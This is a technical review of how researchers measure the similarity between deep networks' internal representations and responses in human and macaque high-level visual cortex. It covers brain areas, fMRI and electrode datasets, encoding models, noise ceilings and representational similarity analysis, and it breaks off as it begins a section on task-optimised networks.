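# Do large vision and language models represent scenes as human high-level visual cortex does? What the alignment studies show

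## The brain areas, the recordings and the networks being compared

Model–brain alignment is the degree to which an artificial neural network's internal responses to a set of images match the brain's responses to the same images, on a stated measure. Neuroscientists began studying it in earnest in the mid-2010s, after finding that networks trained to name the object in a photograph also predicted activity in visual cortex. The networks compared now include language models that receive only a written description of each photograph. Most of the debate is about high-level visual cortex, the later visual areas, which respond more to objects, faces, bodies and scenes than to edges or local contrast.

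### The ventral stream and its areas

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex in the primary visual area (V1), at the back of the head, where each neuron responds to edges and colours in one small part of the view. From there, processing is typically divided into two broad routes (Trepka, Xia and colleagues, 2025, *STSBench*). The dorsal stream runs up towards the top of the head and encodes spatial relations and motion. The ventral stream runs forward along the underside of the brain and supports recognition. Neurons further along the ventral stream respond to larger parts of the view and to more complex features, from textures and curves in the middle area V4 to whole objects and kinds of object in the temporal lobe.

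Allen, Naselaris and Kay (2022), in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset*, showed this change by arranging 10,000 photographs by the similarity of the patterns they evoked in one participant's brain. In V1 and its neighbours V2 and V3, the arrangement bore no clear relation to whether a photograph showed people, animals or inanimate things. In the ventral temporal cortex, further along the stream, photographs of people lay at one end, animals in the middle and inanimate things at the other end. Further forward still, there were tighter clusters, including one of mostly round foods and another of mostly people handling objects. Allen and colleagues warned that this need not mean the cortex encodes meaning, because visual features that tend to accompany a category, such as roundness, could produce the same clusters.

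Within this broad layout lie small patches that respond much more strongly to one kind of picture than to others. Researchers find them with a localiser, a short separate scan in which the participant looks at pictures from several categories. Allen and colleagues used ten, including adult faces, limbs, corridors, cars and written words, and showed them in quick runs of eight pictures from one category. The patches that come up most often in alignment studies are these:

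| Area | Responds most to | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral occipital complex (LOC) | Objects | Side of the occipital lobe, reaching onto the underside |
| Fusiform face area (FFA) | Faces | Middle of the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe |
| Occipital face area (OFA) | Faces | Behind the FFA, on the lower occipital lobe |
| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | Bodies and body parts | Side of the brain, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet |
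| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | Scenes and buildings | Underside, closer to the midline than the FFA |
| Occipital place area (OPA) | Scenes | Upper side of the occipital lobe |
| Retrosplenial complex (RSC) | Scenes | Inner face of the hemisphere |
| Visual word form area (VWFA) | Written words | Underside, usually in the left hemisphere |

Strictly speaking, the EBA, OPA and RSC lie outside the ventral stream, but alignment studies usually count them as high-level visual cortex.

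An area that "responds most to" a category may be less selective than its name implies. For a single neuron, the standard criterion, given in *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition*, is a response at least twice as great to the preferred category as to any other. For a patch in a scan, researchers generally require only a statistically reliable difference, and the FFA does respond to things other than faces. The area identified also depends on the comparison used, most of all for objects. The older definition of the LOC, given in *Cytoarchitectonical analysis and probabilistic mapping of two extrastriate areas*, contrasts objects with scrambled images, while AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, contrasted objects with words.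 *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex* compared each category with the mean of all the others, and objects produced too little activation to define an area. Two papers' scores for "the LOC" may therefore come from somewhat different tissue.

### What the recordings pick up

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow to active tissue supplies more oxygen than the tissue uses, which changes the magnetic signal that the scanner detects. The change peaks about five seconds after an image appears and takes perhaps ten more to fade. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small cubes of tissue that each hold hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and takes one reading per voxel every second or two. A voxel that responds to both faces and houses may hold neurons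 that respond to both, or two intermingled populations that each respond to one, and the scan cannot show which. The advantage of fMRI is that it can cover the whole brain of a healthy volunteer, for as many hours as the volunteer is willing to be scanned.

Electrodes record activity with precise timing but cover little of the brain. A fine electrode inside the cortex picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, and researchers usually measure a neuron's response by counting its spikes in a short window. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the window for V4 ran from 70 to 160 milliseconds after the image appeared. When an electrode picks up several neurons at once, researchers often keep the pooled signal, called multi-unit activity. Intracranial EEG uses electrodes that surgeons have placed on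 or in the brains of patients, mostly people with epilepsy. It tracks the summed electrical activity of a local population of neurons almost instantly, but only at the sites that the patient's treatment required.

Researchers cannot systematically record from single neurons in healthy people, so most single-neuron recordings come from macaques. The macaque ventral stream has the same early stages as the human one, V1, V2 and V4, and ends in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the high-level region used as a stand-in for the human areas in the table. According to *Face, eye, and body selective responses in fusiform gyrus and adjacent cortex*, the discovery of face-selective neurons in the macaque temporal lobe by Gross and colleagues started the research that led to the human face areas. *Discriminable spatial patterns of activation for faces and bodies* notes that other macaque temporal neurons respond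 selectively to hands or to headless bodies. Macaques are an imperfect stand-in because they neither read nor describe what they see, but this is useful for some questions. If macaque IT matches a language model about as well as human cortex does, language ability cannot explain the macaque match.

### The datasets

Encoding models, the regressions that predict brain responses from a network's responses, need thousands of images per person, and until recently no dataset came close to that number. *BOLD5000, a public fMRI dataset while viewing 5000 visual images* (Chang, Pyles and colleagues, 2019) describes an early step toward that scale, with recordings from four people. Allen and colleagues published the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) three years later. By their estimate, it is about 22 times as large as BOLD5000 after accounting for trial quality, and it has become the common dataset for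 testing encoding models.

Allen and colleagues screened 14 volunteers and kept the eight with the cleanest data, so the participants are not a random sample. Each had 30 to 40 sessions over about a year in a 7-tesla scanner (most research scanners are 3-tesla), with voxels 1.8 millimetres across. Each photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap, while the participant looked at a central dot and pressed a button to report whether the picture was new or had appeared before, in that session or any earlier one. Each person was meant to see 10,000 photographs three times each, 1,000 of them common to all eight people and the other 9,000 seen by nobody else. Four people did not finish all their sessions because of absences and the decommissioning of the scanner. Each participant saw between 9,209 and 10,000 distinct photographs, and all eight saw 515 of the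 shared photographs three times. Some papers test their models on those 515 and others on the full 1,000, which is one reason scores from the same dataset do not always match.

The photographs appeared every four seconds, so the slow blood responses to them overlapped. To separate the responses, Allen and colleagues fitted each voxel with the best of 20 response curves, removed noise estimated from the data, and used a form of regression that keeps correlated trials from inflating each other's estimates. After these steps, and with the three viewings averaged, the image accounted for 36% of the variance in a typical visual voxel's responses. The rest was noise that no model could be expected to predict.

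The dataset's photographs come from Microsoft's COCO collection, in which people have outlined the objects in each picture and written several captions for it. The captions let researchers give the same scenes to a text-only model. The pictures show everyday scenes, and at least 90% of those each participant saw contain objects from two or more of COCO's 80 categories. People appear far more often than any other category.

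THINGS-fMRI has fewer participants than NSD but samples its images more systematically. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, argued that earlier large datasets had put size ahead of sampling. They started from a database of 1,854 nameable objects chosen to represent the nouns of American English. Three people viewed photographs of 720 of these objects over 12 sessions in a 3-tesla scanner. They saw 12 different photographs of each object once, 8,640 in all, at one every 4.5 seconds, plus 100 other photographs that were repeated in every session. Those 100 serve as the test set and are the only images for which the noise can be estimated directly. The task was less demanding than NSD's, because participants only had to spot an occasional computer-generated image among the real ones.

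The THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD) contains recordings from macaques viewing images from the same database. For *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*, Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025) implanted grids of electrodes in V1, V4 and IT of two monkeys and recorded multi-unit activity while showing them images for 200 milliseconds each. The monkeys saw 22,248 images once and another 100 images 30 times. Averaging over the 30 viewings makes the responses to these 100 test images far more reliable than any in the fMRI sets. However, the recordings come from only two animals and cover only the patches of cortex under the electrodes.

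NSD and TVSD used different pictures, so a comparison between them mixes differences between species with differences between images. The Triple-N recordings avoid this problem because the macaques saw the 1,000 shared NSD photographs. The project began with recordings from IT, and *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence* adds 8,794 responsive units from V1, V2 and V4 in two animals.

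### Layers, embeddings and model families

A deep network is a chain of layers. The first receives the image as pixel values. Each later layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it, with a simple nonlinear step in between, and training adjusts the weights until the last layer's output serves the training objective. A layer's embedding of a photograph is the list of numbers that layer produces when the trained network processes the photograph. An embedding can contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, but Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* that a random compression to 30,000 left their alignment scores almost unchanged.

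For each brain area, Gokce and colleagues chose the network layer that best predicted it on images not used in the final test. How well each layer predicted human high-level areas in NSD correlated strongly with how well it predicted macaque IT in TVSD (0.96). The correlation was weaker for the earliest areas (0.77). This supports using macaque IT as a stand-in for human high-level areas, but only indirectly, because the same layers could best predict two areas for different reasons.

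Networks differ in architecture, meaning how the layers connect. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet and ResNet slide the same small filters across the whole image, whereas vision transformers cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. What a network learned from matters more for the debate than its architecture.

Supervised classifiers learn from labeled photographs to output the right category. The standard training set, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Most of the 600-odd networks that Gokce and colleagues compared are supervised classifiers, trained on a few hundred to 1.4 million images.

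Self-supervised networks learn from photographs without labels, using a training signal derived from the images themselves. SimCLR, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, takes two random crops of one photograph and alters their colours. Training pulls the embeddings of the two crops together and pushes the embeddings of different photographs apart. DINO, from Meta, does not push different photographs apart. It trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives a different crop of the same photograph.

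Image-text models learn from photographs paired with captions, usually scraped from the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image network and a text network, trained together on 400 million pairs so that a photograph and its caption end up with similar embeddings. Alignment studies mostly use the image network, which takes only pixels as input but was trained to match images with language.

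Text-only language models have never received images as input. To compare one with visual cortex, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used captions that people had written for the NSD photographs. They ran the captions through MPNet, a language model tuned to give similar embeddings to sentences of similar meaning, and used the embeddings to predict the brain's responses to the photographs. An embedding's information about a scene therefore depends on what the caption writer saw and chose to mention. This distinguishes MPNet from CLIP and means that the comparison tests a description that already reflects human perception of the scene.

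A few networks fall outside these families. Allen and colleagues trained one from scratch to predict the NSD responses, so a good match to the brain provides little evidence about whether brains and networks arrive at similar solutions independently. Others are chat models that accept images, which join an image network to a language model.

Networks from all four families can predict, well enough to be useful, how high-level visual areas respond to photographs not used to fit the prediction. Gokce and colleagues found this for networks trained on labels, on images alone and on images with text. Doerig and colleagues found it for language models given captions, and their predictions also reproduced the known preferences of the face, body and place areas.

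This result has four main interpretations, some of which are compatible. The first is that learning to recognise what is in photographs pushes any capable system, brain or network, towards similar internal features. The second, which Doerig and colleagues favour, is that high-level visual cortex turns a scene into a format close to the one in which language models encode its description. The third is that independently built networks converge on a common set of dimensions whatever their training, and that the brain shares those dimensions. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that a flexible regression can predict brain responses from a representation organised quite differently from the brain's, so a high score does not show that the network and the cortex represent scenes in the same way.

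## How alignment is measured

Most alignment scores come from either encoding models or representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers score an encoding model by how well it predicts the brain's responses to new images. RSA, which usually involves no fitting, tests whether the pairs of images that evoke similar responses in the network also do so in the brain. A score of 0.5 therefore means different things under the two methods. Even two encoding models may have scores in different units, so the sceptics' objection that a high score may show very little is hard to judge without knowing how the score was calculated.

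### Encoding models

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested whether networks trained on a handful of broad categories match the brain as well as networks trained on 1,000 narrow ones. Their procedure is fairly typical, so the steps below follow it, with other groups' differences noted.

Researchers run every photograph through the trained network and record the activations of one layer in a table, X, with one row per image and one column per feature (one number in the layer's output). For each voxel, the scans supply a matching column, y, with one response per image. Films need an extra step, because the blood response to each moment arrives seconds later. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, enter each feature into the regression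 several times, at different delays. NSD already provides one estimated response per photograph, so Mehta and Bonner could skip this step.

The next step is to reduce the number of features. A layer with 256 filters on a 13-by-13 grid of positions has 43,264 features. Mehta and Bonner reduce any layer with more than 4,096 features to 4,096 with a sparse random projection, in which each new feature is the sum of a small random selection of the old ones (about 200 in this example), each given a random plus or minus sign. This roughly preserves the distances between images. Gokce and colleagues' compression to 30,000 features had almost no effect on scores, but smaller sizes gave lower scores in their tests of one vision transformer, so reducing to 4,096 probably lowers scores somewhat. The main alternative, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps only the directions along which the network's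 responses to the images vary most. PCA can describe the responses with fewer features, but it discards the low-variance directions without checking whether they help predict brain responses.

The regression predicts a voxel's response as a weighted sum of the features, Xw, where w is a list of weights, one per feature. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* describes a linear function with a ridge penalty as the common choice. With 30,000 features and 9,000 images, a regression without a penalty could reproduce the training responses exactly, noise included, in infinitely many ways. Ridge regression prevents this by making large weights costly. After rescaling each feature and each voxel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it finds the w that minimises

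‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the sum of squared errors over the training images. The second is the sum of squared weights, multiplied by a penalty, α. The solution is w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

The penalty shrinks the weights on some principal components of the network's responses more than others. Let d² be the sum, over the training images, of the squared responses along one component. Ridge regression multiplies the weight that ordinary regression would give that component by d²/(d² + α). If α is 1,000, a component with a d² of 9,000 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with a d² of 90 keeps about 8%. Ridge regression therefore relies mostly on the components along which the network's responses vary a lot, unless the data strongly support a weaker one.

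Noisy voxels need a larger penalty than clean ones, so Mehta and Bonner chose the penalty, α, separately for each voxel. They tried 20 values between 100 and 100 million by five-fold cross-validation, fitting the model on four fifths of the training images, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth had served once as the test. Doerig and colleagues used a variant called fractional ridge regression, which sets how far the weights shrink instead of setting α directly. The fraction ranges from 0, which shrinks the weights to zero, to 1, which leaves the ordinary regression weights unchanged. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* searched fractions from 0.1 to 1, with finer steps above 0.9, and chose one for each voxel.

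The layer also has to be chosen without the test images. If 12 layers predict an area equally well, one of them will still score highest on any set of test images by luck, and reporting that score would overstate the match. The bias would be greater for networks with more layers. Mehta and Bonner therefore set aside a fifth of each participant's training images, score every layer on them, average the scores over participants and keep the best layer for the area. They then refit the model on all the training images. Gokce and colleagues guard against the same bias with nested cross-validation, where an outer loop compares layers and an inner loop picks the penalty.

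The model then predicts the responses to the test images. For each voxel, Mehta and Bonner compute the Pearson correlation, r, between the predicted and measured responses across images. They average r over the voxels of an area and then over participants. Correlation ignores the overall size of the responses, so a model that predicts every response at half its true strength scores the same as one that gets the strength right. The coefficient of determination, R², penalises such errors. Dupré la Tour and colleagues treat both as acceptable measures.

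### The noise ceiling

A voxel's response to a photograph varies from one viewing to the next. A model that receives only the photograph makes the same prediction each time, so it can predict at most the part of the response that repeats. The noise ceiling is the size of that part. NSD provides a signal-to-noise value, s, for every voxel, and *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* explains how to convert it to a noise ceiling.

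Start by rescaling a voxel's responses so that their total variance is 1. For each image, take the variance of the responses across its viewings, then average over images. This average estimates the noise variance, σₙ². The rest, 1 − σₙ², estimates the variance that the images cause, or the signal variance, σₛ². The signal-to-noise value is the ratio of the two standard deviations, s = σₛ/σₙ. (For a very noisy voxel, the estimated noise variance can exceed 1, and the signal then counts as zero.)

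Averaging n viewings of an image leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by n. The share of the variance that a perfect model could explain is therefore σₛ²/(σₛ² + σₙ²/n). Dividing the top and bottom by σₙ² gives

explainable share = s²/(s² + 1/n)

The highest possible r is the square root of this share. The table gives some values.

| Signal-to-noise value, s | Explainable share, one viewing | Explainable share, three viewings | Highest possible r, three viewings |
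|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 11% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 43% | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 26% | 52% | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 75% | 0.87 |

Researchers usually drop voxels below some value of s, and a stricter cut-off normally raises the average raw score even though the network is the same. The common cut-off of 0.2, which Mehta and Bonner use, includes some voxels in which even a perfect model would explain only about 11% of the variance. Gokce and colleagues drop voxels with a ceiling below 10%, which is nearly equivalent, at an s of about 0.19 for three viewings. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* keeps only voxels above 0.5, and *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* uses 0.6.

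The ceiling also depends on how many times participants saw each test image. For their RSA, Mehta and Bonner used the 907 shared NSD photographs for which they had data from all eight participants, and averaged the available viewings. When a participant saw a photograph only once, the ceiling for a voxel with an s of 0.2 is 4%, not 11%. The macaque dataset TVSD has 30 viewings of each test image. Gokce and colleagues put its average ceiling at 0.98, compared with 0.55 for NSD and 0.35 for a set of magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

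The ceiling is an estimate and can be too high or too low. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* notes that even the true ceiling depends on how researchers estimate the test responses, so the same scans can have different ceilings after different processing. The method also counts anything that changes between viewings as noise. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, participants did two different tasks with the same pictures, and the method counts the real effect of the task as noise. The NSD participants had to report whether they had seen each photograph before, so some of what the method counts as noise in their data is presumably a real response to familiarity. This is reasonable for models that receive only the image, because they could not predict such responses, but it would be too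 strict for a model that also received the viewing history.

### Converting between scores

Suppose that a model's predictions for a voxel correlate with the measured responses at r = 0.5, and that the voxel's ceiling is 40%. The model explains 25% of the total variance (r²), which is 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%, of the explainable variance. Some papers instead divide r by its highest possible value, √0.40, which gives about 0.79. The same predictions can therefore be reported as 0.5, 25%, 62.5% or 0.79. The table compares this voxel with a noisier one, with an s of 0.2.

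| | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (explainable share of variance) | 40% | 11% |
| Raw r | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| r² | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Share of explainable variance, r²/ceiling | 62.5% | 84% |
| Noise-normalised r, r/√ceiling | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The model predicts voxel A better by the raw score and voxel B better by the normalised score. Both rankings are valid because the raw score measures how much of the recorded activity the model predicts, while the normalised score measures how much of the predictable activity it predicts.

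Studies report alignment in different units. Mehta and Bonner report raw r for their encoding models, Gokce and colleagues report noise-normalised r, and *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* reports r² divided by the ceiling. Doerig and colleagues show raw correlations in their brain maps and ceiling-corrected ones in their comparisons of models by region, so those two sets of numbers are not comparable.

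One paper's averages usually cannot be converted exactly into another's units. If two voxels have r values of 0.2 and 0.8, their average r is 0.5, which squares to 0.25, but the average of their r² values is 0.34. Papers also treat negative correlations differently. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* sets them to zero, because squaring would otherwise count a prediction in the wrong direction as explained variance. Mehta and Bonner leave them in. In an area where a model predicts nothing, chance correlations average about zero if the negative ones are left in, and above zero if they are set to zero.

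Normalising also makes scores in noisy voxels unstable. If voxel B's true ceiling were 11% but the estimate came out at 7%, the model would appear to explain 129% of the explainable variance. Cut-offs on s exist partly to avoid this. The safest comparisons are between networks in a single paper, on the same voxels and test images. A small difference between two papers' scores means very little.

### Dividing up the explained variance

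When an encoding model predicts an area's responses, Dupré la Tour and colleagues infer that the area carries some of the information in the model's features, which is a weaker conclusion than that the area represents those features. In their example, people watched short silent film clips, and the researchers predicted brain responses from labels that annotators had given to each two seconds of film, such as the kinds of object and action on screen. The labels predicted responses in category-selective areas, as expected, but also in early visual areas and areas that respond to motion, which presumably do not encode object category. This happened because a film's content is correlated with its low-level properties. For example, a clip of a running animal also contains a lot of movement.

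Researchers usually handle such overlaps with variance partitioning. They fit one model with feature set A, one with feature set B, and one with both. Suppose A alone explains 20% of a voxel's variance on new images, B alone explains 25%, and the joint model explains 28%. The variance that only A explains is the joint score minus B's score, or 3%. The variance that only B explains is 28% minus 20%, or 8%. Either set can explain the remaining 17%. The subtraction works only with explained variance, because correlations do not add up in this way.

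Dupré la Tour and colleagues used banded ridge regression, which gives each feature set its own penalty, to fit the film labels together with features that describe the motion in each part of the screen. After a similar decomposition, the labels predicted only the category-selective areas, and the motion features predicted only the early and motion-sensitive areas. The joint model predicted less well with a single penalty for both feature sets.

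The 17% in the example could come from A, from B, or from something that both reflect, and this method cannot separate these sources. A feature set's own share also depends on the set it is compared with. If B is a weak model of what the eyes receive, A's own share includes visual information that a better B would have captured. Because the joint model has more weights to fit, it can predict responses to new images worse than one of the single models does, which gives the other feature set a negative share.

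Two newer variants address parts of this. *Net2Brain* (Bersch, Vilas and colleagues, 2025), a software toolbox for comparing networks with brains, includes both. Stacked encoding combines several feature sets through a weighted sum. Structured variance partitioning uses known relationships among the feature sets. For example, researchers can use the fixed order of a network's layers to investigate where in the network useful information first appears.

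### Representational similarity analysis

A network layer may have 4,096 features and a brain area 3,000 voxels, and no feature corresponds to any particular voxel. Encoding models solve this problem by fitting weights. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that RSA avoids it by describing each system only by the relations between images. For every pair of images, the researcher computes how different the two response patterns are. The most common measure in this literature is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two patterns, computed across voxels for the brain and across features for the network. These distances form a dissimilarity matrix. Two systems that received the same images have matrices of the same size, however many units each has, and the RSA score is the correlation between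 the two matrices.

In a toy example with four photographs, A and B show people, C shows an empty street, and D shows an empty kitchen. The four images make six pairs.

| Pair | Brain dissimilarity | Brain rank | Model dissimilarity | Model rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (people, people) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| A–C (people, street) | 0.9 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
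| A–D (people, kitchen) | 0.8 | 4 | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| B–C (people, street) | 0.7 | 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| B–D (people, kitchen) | 1.0 | 6 | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| C–D (street, kitchen) | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared rank differences and m is the number of pairs. Here D is 16 and m is 6, so the score is 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. In both the brain and the model, the two pictures of people are alike and the two empty places are alike. The score is below 1 because the four mixed pairs are in a different order in the brain than in the model.

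The Pearson correlation between the same two columns is 0.80. It is higher because it reflects the size of the gaps, and both systems have a large gap between the two similar pairs and the four mixed ones. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation, arguing that nobody knows how distances between neural patterns translate into distances between fMRI patterns, so it is safer to test only whether a model predicts their order. When some models predict ties, for example because they make all pairs from different categories equally dissimilar, they recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's τ_A, which is 0.47 in the toy example. Mehta and Bonner use Spearman's rank correlation, while Doerig and colleagues use Pearson's correlation. RSA scores, like encoding scores, are therefore not interchangeable between papers.

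Real studies use many more pairs. The 907 NSD photographs in Mehta and Bonner's analysis make 410,871 pairs. For the macaque recordings, they used 5,000 of the images that the monkeys saw once rather than the 100 repeated images, which make only 4,950 pairs. They fit no weights, but RSA still requires a choice of layer, which they made using separate images.

RSA has its own noise ceiling, which researchers usually estimate from the agreement between people. They correlate each participant's matrix with the average matrix of the other participants to get a lower bound, and with the average matrix of all participants to get an upper bound. A model that scores between the two does about as well as any model could with data that noisy. Without a ceiling for comparison, RSA scores can look poor. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that the highest correlations in two well-known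 early comparisons of networks and the human brain were below 0.2. In the one by Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, the lower bound of the ceiling was only about 0.15 to 0.2, so the best networks may have been close to the limit of the data. The other, by Cichy and colleagues, had no ceiling, so its scores are hard to interpret.

### Maps and regions

RSA needs a group of voxels, which researchers can choose in two ways. In an analysis by region, they define an area in advance, such as the FFA or the whole ventral stream, and calculate one score for it. In a searchlight analysis, they draw a small ball around one voxel, calculate the RSA score for the voxels inside it, assign that score to the central voxel, and repeat this for every voxel. This produces a map of where in the brain the match is strong.

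Doerig and colleagues used a searchlight to map where caption embeddings from the language model MPNet match the brain, and large predefined regions to compare MPNet with other models. The searchlight map showed matches across a large network of higher visual areas in the ventral, lateral and parietal parts of the visual system. A searchlight can find a match outside predefined regions, but it requires correcting for thousands of statistical tests, and a searchlight ball near a border may mix voxels from two areas. A predefined region gives one fairly stable score but hides any differences within it. For example, the ventral region in NSD's division of the visual system is large enough to contain both face areas and place areas, so a model could match its overall layout and still be poor at distinguishing one face from another.

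Encoding models produce a map without a searchlight, because each voxel has its own score. Doerig and colleagues' encoding map covered much the same areas as their searchlight map. They also compared the encoding scores with a benchmark other than the noise ceiling: the correlation between a voxel's responses in one participant and the average responses of the other seven at the same location. The model's predictions came close to this level in all the regions and exceeded it for some voxels. They could exceed it because the model was fitted to that participant's own data, so it can capture individual patterns that an average of other people cannot. Agreement between people is therefore an easier target than the noise ceiling.

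### What each measure leaves out

Two networks, A and B, could both represent whether a scene contains people and how bright its background is, with the response to people varying ten times as much as the response to brightness in A and a tenth as much in B. An encoding model would predict a people-selective voxel equally well from either, because the regression can multiply the people feature by whatever factor it needs. More generally, a regression without a penalty makes the same predictions from two layers if the features of one are an invertible linear transformation of the features of the other. A ridge penalty limits this freedom by penalizing the large weights needed to use weak directions. But many researchers, including Mehta and Bonner, first rescale every feature to the same variance, which removes the difference between A and B before the regression starts.

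Regression can also leave features unused. If 50 of a layer's 1,000 dimensions are enough to predict an area, the other 950 get weights near zero, and the score barely drops. A network could therefore organise scenes very differently from the cortex and still score well, as long as its features include the information that drives the cortex. The sceptics' view rests largely on this point. Predicting the network from the brain would reveal the unused dimensions, and the section on tests built to separate networks from brains covers attempts to do so.

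Plain RSA has no such freedom, but its results depend on how much each feature varies across images. The squared distance between two response patterns is the sum of the squared differences along each dimension. Suppose that two images typically differ by 10 units on network A's people feature and by 1 unit on its brightness feature. These contribute 100 and 1 to the squared distance, so A's dissimilarity matrix depends almost entirely on people. If network B has the same features with the scales reversed, its matrix depends almost entirely on brightness. Compared with a brain area that distinguishes people from places, A will score well and B will score close to zero, though both networks contain the same information. The correlation distance has the same limitation, because it is half the squared distance between patterns that have been shifted to a mean of 0 and scaled to a length of 1.

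Whether this is a fault depends on what a study is trying to measure. The amount of activity a system devotes to a distinction is arguably part of how it organises scenes, so a measure of organisation should tell A and B apart, as RSA does. But RSA can miss much of the information a system contains, because a distinction that matters for behaviour may account for only a small part of the variance. fMRI is also an imperfect measure of organisation. When finely intermingled neurons carry a distinction, the differences between voxels may be weak, and RSA will then underweight that distinction in the brain's matrix.

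Noise also complicates RSA because two viewings of the same photograph produce slightly different patterns, which makes measured distances between images too large on average. Some versions of RSA correct for this by computing distances across independent measurements, but Mehta and Bonner state that theirs does not. Because noise inflates the distances for all pairs by fairly similar amounts, it probably distorts a rank correlation less than the distances themselves.

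Some methods fall between encoding models and RSA. Weighted RSA adjusts how much different parts of the data count. Another hybrid, which Bersch and colleagues call veRSA, uses an encoding model to predict every voxel's response to the test images, builds a dissimilarity matrix from the predictions and compares it with the brain's. The regression can rescale the network's features, but the predicted voxels, taken together, must still reproduce the brain's pattern of similarities. A network that passes this test but fails plain RSA has the relevant information, weighted differently from the brain. Because encoding models and RSA measure different things, they can rank the same networks differently, which matters when comparing model families.

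The uncertainty that papers report covers only some sources of variation. Mehta and Bonner get their error bars by redrawing the test images at random 1,000 times while keeping the same eight participants, networks and layers. They also run a test across the eight participants that keeps the images fixed. They state that the two together do not test whether a result would hold for new people looking at new images. This limitation applies to the whole field because the main datasets have so few participants.

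### Newer readouts

The readout, the step that maps a network's features to a brain response, has become a research topic in its own right. A plain linear readout learns a separate weight for every feature at every image position, for every voxel. In Gokce and colleagues' comparison, these readouts averaged 230 million weights.

One way to reduce the number of weights is to model where in the image a voxel responds separately from which features it responds to. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* gives each voxel a pooling field, which picks out part of the image, and one weight for each type of feature. For a layer with 256 filters on a 13-by-13 grid, this takes at most 169 numbers for the position and 256 for the features, or 425 in total, compared with 43,264 for a full linear readout. This assumes that a voxel responds to the same features throughout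 its pooling field.

Gokce and colleagues use a readout based on cross-attention, which is borrowed from transformers. A vision transformer produces a list of numbers for each patch of the image. The readout has a small set of learned queries, each of which weights the patches by their content and takes the weighted average. A query that has learned to give faces high weight can therefore collect information from a face anywhere in the image, which a fixed linear weighting cannot do. A separate linear layer for each person and brain area then turns these averages into predicted responses. They also trained a version in which all participants share the same queries and attention weights, and only the final linear layer differs between participants.

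| Dataset | Linear, one person at a time | Attention, one person at a time | Attention, shared between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVSD (macaque) | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.846 |
| NSD (human fMRI) | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.724 |
| THINGS-fMRI (human) | 0.458 | 0.461 | 0.487 |
| THINGS-MEG (human) | 0.453 | 0.410 | 0.414 |
| Average of six datasets | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.527 |

The scores are noise-normalised correlations. The version shared across people used about 21 million parameters on average, less than a tenth as many as the linear readout. It did better on both fMRI datasets and the macaque recordings, but worse on the magnetoencephalography data. For NSD, attention helped only when it was shared across people, which suggests that much of the mapping from images to responses is common across brains and that one person's data are not enough to learn it well.

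A better readout raises the score without changing the network's representation, so a score obtained with attention is not comparable with one from a linear readout. It is also harder to interpret because attention is nonlinear, and some of the computation that predicts brain responses happens in the readout rather than in the network. Gokce and colleagues therefore kept the linear readout for their main comparison of networks. They wanted to measure the brain-related structure that is linearly accessible in each network, not the best prediction that a powerful readout could extract.

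## The view that networks become brain-like by learning the same visual tasks

In the early 2010s, neuroscientists could use banks of edge detectors to predict fairly accurately how V1 neurons would respond to new images, but they had no comparable model for V4 or IT. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) searched for a network that could recognise objects as well as people do, without fitting it to neurons in V4 or IT, and then checked whether its layers resembled those areas.

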